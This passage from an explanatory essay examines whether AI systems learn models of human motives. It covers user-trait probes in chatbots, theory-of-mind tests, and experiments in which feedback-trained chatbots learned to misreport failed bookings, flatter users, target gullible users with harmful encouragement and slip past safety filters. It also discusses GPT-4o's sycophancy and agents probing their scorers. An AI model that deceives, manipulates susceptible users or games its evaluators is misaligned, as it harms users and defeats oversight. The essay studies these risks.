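Suppose, to add some invented details, that half the engineers want overtime and come out after hours 90 per cent of the time, while the rest come only 10 per cent of the time. If the robot can't tell them apart, it only needs to know that an engineer comes half the time. If it can read their names, it needs to know who usually comes, but it could store this as a list of names and percentages without representing why they come. If it also knew which engineers want overtime, it could store one fact about several people and guess that they would accept a Sunday shift too. A robot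 with little memory might therefore come to represent motives because doing so is more efficient, but the theorem doesn't require this. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that models can represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

The case for modelling motives is stronger when circumstances change. Richens and Everitt showed, in an earlier result that Richens and colleagues cite, that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. If the company stops paying for overtime, the list of names will be wrong, and only a robot that knows why some engineers came can predict that they will stop.

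Two of the theorem's assumptions fit people badly. It requires an environment whose probabilities never change, but Carroll's participants changed how they played as they got used to an agent. It also requires that the agent can observe everything relevant, but nobody can observe a motive directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) later extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment, which is closer to the situation of an assistant guessing what its user wants.

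The theorem doesn't apply to AlphaZero because AlphaZero has only one goal. For machines that people direct to carry out many long tasks, the theorem supports the claim that a self-improving AI would seek to understand human motives, to the extent that success depends on how people respond. A general-purpose office assistant would have to learn a lot about its colleagues' behaviour, while a machine that carries out long chemical syntheses in a sealed laboratory might have to learn almost nothing about anyone.

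### Building AI without human models

Some safety researchers would like to keep advanced AI from modelling people in detail. Yudkowsky has described a "behaviorist genie", an AI that carries out orders but is designed not to model minds in more detail than its makers have approved. It could still understand materials and machines extremely well, and so achieve some very important things. The restriction would remove several dangers that depend on a detailed understanding of minds, such as the AI manipulating its programmers. It would also severely limit the AI, which couldn't work out what people value or easily reason about itself. If human monitors had to approve every new topic, they might not keep up with an AI that tried to open a new one every second.

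Kumar and Garrabrant, who wrote as researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a more cautious case. They think too few people are working on safe AI that doesn't model humans, though they don't want to ban human models. Their main argument is that these models make an AI's work harder to check. If an AI designs a transport system for a new city, people will inspect the design before building it. A design that looks good to the inspectors is probably good if the AI knows nothing about them, but if it has a detailed model of them, the design may look good because the AI has learned what they approve of.

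An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the inspectors pass 90 per cent of good designs and 10 per cent of bad ones, but pass 60 per cent of bad ones if the AI has learned what the inspectors tend to overlook. The table shows what happens to 100 designs from each of three AIs.

| AI | Good designs produced | Good designs passed | Bad designs passed | Passed designs that are good |
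|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no human model | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90 per cent |
| Has a human model, no better at design | 50 | 45 | 30 | 60 per cent |
| Has a human model, much better at design | 90 | 81 | 6 | 93 per cent |

The last row gives the obvious reply that performance suffers without a human model. An AI that doesn't know when people travel or how far they will walk to a station will design a poor transport system. With these numbers, the human model makes a design that passes more trustworthy only if at least 86 per cent of the AI's designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that modelling people may be the best way to do well at many tasks, and that without it people would have to specify exactly what they want, which they usually do badly. They also admit that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them.

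They also worry about programming errors. If an AI's objective is to solve puzzles and someone gets the sign wrong, it will be bad at puzzles. If the objective is to satisfy human preferences, the same mistake could produce an AI that knows those preferences well and works against them. According to both this argument and the one about inspection, a model of people makes a faulty machine worse. The same is true of the faulty robot in Carey's example if it learns how to avoid being switched off.

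Oversight is a further difficulty for the proposal. People want to keep an AI safe by checking its reasoning and correcting what they don't like, but if its success depends on satisfying them, it has a reason to learn what satisfies them. An AI without human models would therefore have to work with less supervision of its thinking, and might go wrong in ways that supervision would have caught. Kumar and Garrabrant recognise that a form of this problem remains even if the AI knows nothing about its inspectors, because engineers who keep rejecting and repairing it will tend to end up with a version whose remaining faults the inspectors can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure towards hidden faults is weaker than it would be if the AI modelled its inspectors directly, because it acts only when people reject a version, not every time the AI chooses an output.

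They also suggest that the choice of training data could make human models less likely to develop "by default". An AI that learns in computer-generated virtual worlds should be less likely to acquire them than one that learns from human text and video. Jha and colleagues trained agents in virtual kitchens of this kind, and the agents cooperated well with people, so an AI can be useful to people without learning from human data. Such an AI may not be harmless, though, as Jha and colleagues say it is unclear whether a similar method could produce a machine able to harm people it has never met.

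A less drastic option is to steer AI toward tasks that need little knowledge of people, such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing. An AI that designs turbine blades would have few reasons to learn about human motives, though it might still benefit from knowing which designs its inspectors usually approve.

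## Chatbots trained on human text and on user approval

Chatbot developers do the opposite of what Kumar and Garrabrant suggest. They first train the model on an enormous amount of human-written text, then often train it on people's reactions to its replies. Knowledge of people is useful at both stages, but for different reasons.

### Why predicting text rewards knowing the author

In the first stage, the model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training reduces the model's loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and 1/4 gives 2 bits.

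Nobody tells the model who wrote the passage, but knowing would often help. As an invented example, suppose that half the people who write "I was up all night with my" are parents and half are students. Parents continue with "baby" 80 per cent of the time and "essay" 20 per cent of the time, while students do the reverse. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving each word a probability of 1/2, so its average loss is 1 bit. If the earlier sentences reveal who is writing, the model can use the 80 and 20 per cent figures, and its average loss falls to

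−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

Working out what kind of person is writing therefore saves 0.28 bits. This is the value of information again, as with the bookings, but measured by how much the predictions improve.

Knowing an author's motives can help a model predict text in the same way. Two customers may describe the same broken kettle, but the one who wants a refund will end her letter differently from the one who wants an apology. The gain depends on how much the motive affects the text, and a crude rule, such as expecting "refund" after "receipt", might capture most of it. Training a model to predict text therefore favors some kind of representation of people, but only experiments can show how good that representation becomes.

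### Reading the user's traits inside the model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a model of the user inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly released chatbot from Meta. They had language models play users of a known age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status, which gave them 13,900 conversations. They then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a trait from the numbers a network computes internally:

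probability of the trait = σ(x · θ)

Here x is a list of 5,120 numbers from the network, θ is the weight the probe gives to each of them, and σ turns the weighted total into a number between 0 and 1. The best probe for each trait was 94 to 98 per cent accurate on conversations not used in training.

For these probes, Chen and colleagues added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", to prompt a guess. A second set of probes read the network's state at the end of the user's message, without this addition. The best of these were still 91 to 96 per cent accurate, so the network held the information during ordinary conversation.

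A network can hold information without using it, so Chen and colleagues also changed its internal state in the direction that their probes associated with a trait. They asked 30 questions about each trait, and GPT-4 could match the altered replies to the right trait in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the unaltered chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its internal state towards low socioeconomic status for the user, it claimed there were no direct flights.

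The probes did less well with real people. In a study with 19 participants, they were right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time after six turns of conversation. Their average accuracy over all turns was 70 per cent for men and 59 per cent for women. The role-played users may have been easier to classify because they were more stereotyped. One man complained that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses because it had classified him as a woman, so a chatbot's model of a user can affect its answers even when the model is wrong.

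These results don't prove that text prediction alone produced the user model, because Meta had also trained LLaMa2Chat to hold conversations. Running the same probes on the network before its chat training would help settle this. Age and education may help a chatbot guess what someone wants, but they are not motives, and a person who knows only a stranger's age knows very little about why the stranger is asking.

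### Tests of reasoning about other minds

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to track what others believe, want and intend. In the story used for a classic test, Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. Predicting where Maxi will look requires keeping his false belief separate from the truth.

A chatbot might pass a false-belief test because it has read the story many times. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Kosinski tried to rule this out in 2024 by having an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new stories. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2023, Ullman had instead made small changes to the stories that removed the false belief. In one standard story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. If the bag is transparent,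 she can see the popcorn, so the right answer changes. GPT-3.5 often solved the original story but gave the same kind of answer to the altered one, where it was wrong.

Those models are old, but newer ones still have the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, reports that the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but are still brittle under simple changes to the tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that models trained to reason before they answer handle such changes better. These models may simply read the story more carefully, which would improve their scores without improving their understanding of minds.

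The survey also describes evidence that the ability involves more than responding to patterns in wording. In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave false-belief stories to two fairly small models and trained linear probes on their internal states. The probes could identify what a character believed separately from what was true in the story. When the researchers shifted these states along the directions the probes had found, the models' answers changed, even on tasks not used to train the probes. So even small models can represent a belief without treating it as true, although they don't use this ability reliably.

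Most of these tests concern beliefs, but understanding people's motives requires more than that. *CogToM* (2026), a newer collection of tests, includes seven kinds of task about intentions. In one, the model reads about a failed action and has to work out what the person was trying to do. In another, it has to infer what a speaker wants from an indirect hint. Even a perfect score would be evidence only that a model can work out a motive when prompted to, whereas a chatbot in use has to notice for itself that the motive matters.

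### Training on the approval of simulated users

In the second stage, people's reactions become part of the training objective. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns if some of those people are easy to exploit. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

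1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, who each begin with a different problem or request.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

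They tried this in four settings. In one, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed with an error that users couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of it. In another, users asked political questions, and the chatbot learned to agree with even extreme views. In a third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.

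The fourth setting resembled therapy. Users described a problem such as gambling or drinking, and some wanted to hear that they could carry on. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage everyone. Williams and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by having most users reward good advice. They called the others "gameable" because harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot saw notes that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on it, and the rest as independent.

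Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The selection rule may help explain how so few users had so much influence. Only 6.25 per cent of conversations counted as a thumbs-up, so if the gameable users gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the positive examples.

The chatbot could pick out gullible users without being told who they were. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gullible and other users, the notes on the two groups differed only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gullible users and 20 per cent of those with the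 others.

The chatbot's behavior had therefore come to include a model of humans that predicts their approval, though nobody had asked for one. But its replies varied slightly at random, and training reinforced the ones that earned high ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot chose to profile its users to get better ratings.

Williams and colleagues also had one of the trained chatbots write private notes before it replied. In these notes, the chatbot nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and in some it openly considered manipulating the user for his own benefit. The notes are weak evidence of a plan, because the instructions pressed the chatbot very hard to explain its deepest motives, and a language model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer.

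### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues expected this behaviour to be easy to prevent, and were surprised that it wasn't. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

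They then had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

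In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings. The chatbot learned instead to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often found little or no change in the trained chatbots. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the tests found no difference. A test can't detect what a chatbot has learned about susceptible users if it never presents the chatbot with one.

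### What simulated users cannot show

The simulated users were language models, and in most settings the chatbot started as the same model that played the user. The chatbot may therefore have learned to exploit the quirks of a language model pretending to be a person. The designers also decided which users would be gameable and what cues would identify them. We can't tell from the results how many real people would reward such replies, or how easily a chatbot could recognise them.

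Williams and colleagues claim only that this behaviour can arise in plausible conditions, and they accept that parts of their simulation are unrealistic. Testing it on real people would have been expensive and probably unethical, so they cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on ratings from human evaluators can teach a model to mislead them on factual and programming questions. That finding makes the simulation's result more believable, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would single out vulnerable people. A model usually knows nothing about its evaluator, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general.

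### When the chatbot can't see what each user wants

The approval calculation for insecure users implied that a chatbot should flatter everyone if it can't tell its users apart, and only the susceptible ones if it can. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found a similar contrast in training. They used an existing program that rewards a chatbot for how good a simulated user feels after talking with it about a personal problem. In the program's standard mix, 24.6 per cent of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They varied this share from 0 to 50 per cent and hid each user's goal from the chatbot.

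The researchers then tested the chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the writers to be at fault. The original chatbot told 34 per cent of these writers that they had done nothing wrong. This figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of approval-seeking users in training. Without any such users, it stayed at 34 to 36 per cent.

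The increase could mean that the chatbot had become worse at recognising fault, or that it still recognised fault but had become more willing to excuse it. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of blameless writers the chatbot clears, F is the share of at-fault writers it clears, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means the chatbot separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it clears people more readily. In the second row of the table, F is the original figure plus the average rise seen in training runs with approval-seeking users, and H is the value that would leave d′ unchanged.

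| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 61 per cent | 34 per cent | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Same discrimination, lower bar | 73 per cent | 47 per cent | 0.69 | −0.27 |

The actual results looked much like the second row. With the standard mix of users, the chatbots cleared 67 to 78 per cent of blameless writers. Their d′ stayed the same or rose slightly, so they could tell who was at fault as well as before, but they excused more people. Asking for honesty hardly helped. The share of at-fault writers whom the chatbots cleared rose by 11 percentage points among those who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who made no request.

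When Zhang and colleagues told the chatbot each user's goal during training, it learned to clear at least 96 per cent of the users who asked for approval, whether or not they were at fault, and to judge the others more strictly than the original chatbot did. The added information changed whom the chatbot flattered but did not make its judgements of fault more accurate.

Williams's chatbot learned to tell apart users with identical openings, while Zhang's did not. In Zhang's training, opening messages gave only weak clues to the user's goal, and the chatbot rarely criticised anyone, so it had few chances to learn who would welcome criticism. Her tests also allowed just one reply, so the chatbot could not find out more about the user. A learning system may not discover that modelling people would help unless its training includes replies that work for some users and not others.

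Zhang and colleagues' experiments also used simulated users, and mostly one family of chatbot. They did examine six other chatbots released after similar training. Among writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty, five of the six cleared more than the models they were based on did. But those chatbots differ from their original models in several ways, so the mix of users may not be the cause.

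### Hearts from real users

Meta has trained chatbots on users' reactions. In Han, Chen and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), users of Meta AI could add a heart to a reply, and about 0.1 per cent of replies received one. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then trained a larger chatbot with a reward that combined these predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety.

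A live test compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts. The version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the one with a larger weight received 28 per cent more. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful. Its helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts increased, and its safety scores fell too.

When the weight was too large, the chatbot began adding phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" to its replies. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so farewells tended to coincide with the reward. The chatbot learned what triggered hearts instead of what users wanted, which required no model of why people gave hearts or how users differed. Han and colleagues did not report whether it treated susceptible people differently, so their experiment doesn't confirm the most worrying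 result from the simulations.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot that pleased its users too much is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

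OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

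This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs data may have caused most of the shift or only some of it. The company also said that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that it did so in general. If a chatbot can learn from memory which users like flattery, the general flattery that Zhang and colleagues found could become targeted.

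OpenAI had certainly not specified sycophancy, since its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The warning signs before the release were weak. OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It has since said it would add such tests and allow problems of this kind to block a release.

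OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people later regret. But rewarding later approval can also give a chatbot a reason to change its users, as with the undermining remark.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy doesn't require much understanding of people. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, studies how often a chatbot endorses a false belief its user has revealed. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of its explanation, training produces more agreement if replies that agree with the user earn a higher reward on average than replies that correct the user.

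A simple case illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the chatbot can either agree or correct the user, and training penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour, with a strength of β. If agreement earns Δ more reward than correction, the best policy is

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

A chatbot that used to agree 30 per cent of the time will agree 54 per cent of the time if Δ equals β, and 76 per cent if Δ is twice β. Even a slight preference for agreement among people can cause a shift this large, as long as the preference is consistent and the penalty is weak. The chatbot only has to recognise what the user believes, which the user has often just stated.

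Later work has found sycophancy in more forms. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues extended the measurements from factual agreement to emotional validation and moral approval. That year, Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm made it more likely to go along with false statements when the user was emotional. But the same chatbot can look very different on different tests. On a widely used sycophancy test, most of Zhang and colleagues' chatbots scored within about 4 percentage points of the original, although they told writers who were at fault that they weren't 6 to 25 percentage points more often.

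### Persuasive ability

A chatbot that could change people's minds might seem to understand them very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional fundraisers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. On average, the models changed people's political opinions more than any of these groups did.

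The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also tested the AI with its replies limited to roughly human length and speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Opinion shift compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points less |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points less |
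| AI with human limits | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | |

With these limits, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 when unrestricted. Across the groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor, so people seem to have responded to the quantity of information whether or not it was true.

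This suggests that the AI's advantage came more from writing quickly than from insight into the person it was talking to. The advantage held in 45 of the 49 groups of participants the researchers examined, which also fits a method that works on nearly everyone. The evidence isn't conclusive, because slowing the AI down and shortening its replies also made people feel less well understood, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't say exactly why making more claims persuades people.

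In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

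The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade and told it what strategy to use, so its success shows what it can do when asked and is not evidence that it wants to persuade anyone. The same is true of Claude's skill at speeding up code.

### Trying to find out more

A chatbot can have a model of people, and even use it to win approval, without trying to improve it. Chen and colleagues' probes are good evidence that chatbots have such models, and the experiments with simulated users show that training can lead chatbots to use them. There is much less evidence that chatbots seek out information about people because it would be useful.

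Experience with commercial chatbots supports Laidlaw and colleagues' argument that rating replies one at a time discourages chatbots from asking questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in commercial use, reports that users seldom gave a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did react to the final answer. Models trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers higher than questions. Partly for this reason, the developers did not train the chatbots directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

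Some AI agents appear to investigate what determines their score. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents involved in a July hacking incident seemed mainly to be trying to understand the program that scored them.

The version of Williams and colleagues' experiment with identical openings comes closest to testing whether chatbots do the same with people. Their chatbot had to use the conversation to tell users apart, but it may only have reacted to what the user wrote next. If it had learned to seek information, its first reply should have become better at drawing out the difference between the two types of user. Researchers could check this by showing first exchanges from before and after the chatbot's training to a separate program and measuring how well it guesses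 the user's type. They should also train a second chatbot with users who all reward the same replies. If the second chatbot's first replies became just as revealing, the questions would probably be a habit of conversation. If first replies became more revealing only where the answer affected the reward, that would be evidence that the chatbot had learned to ask because the answer was useful.
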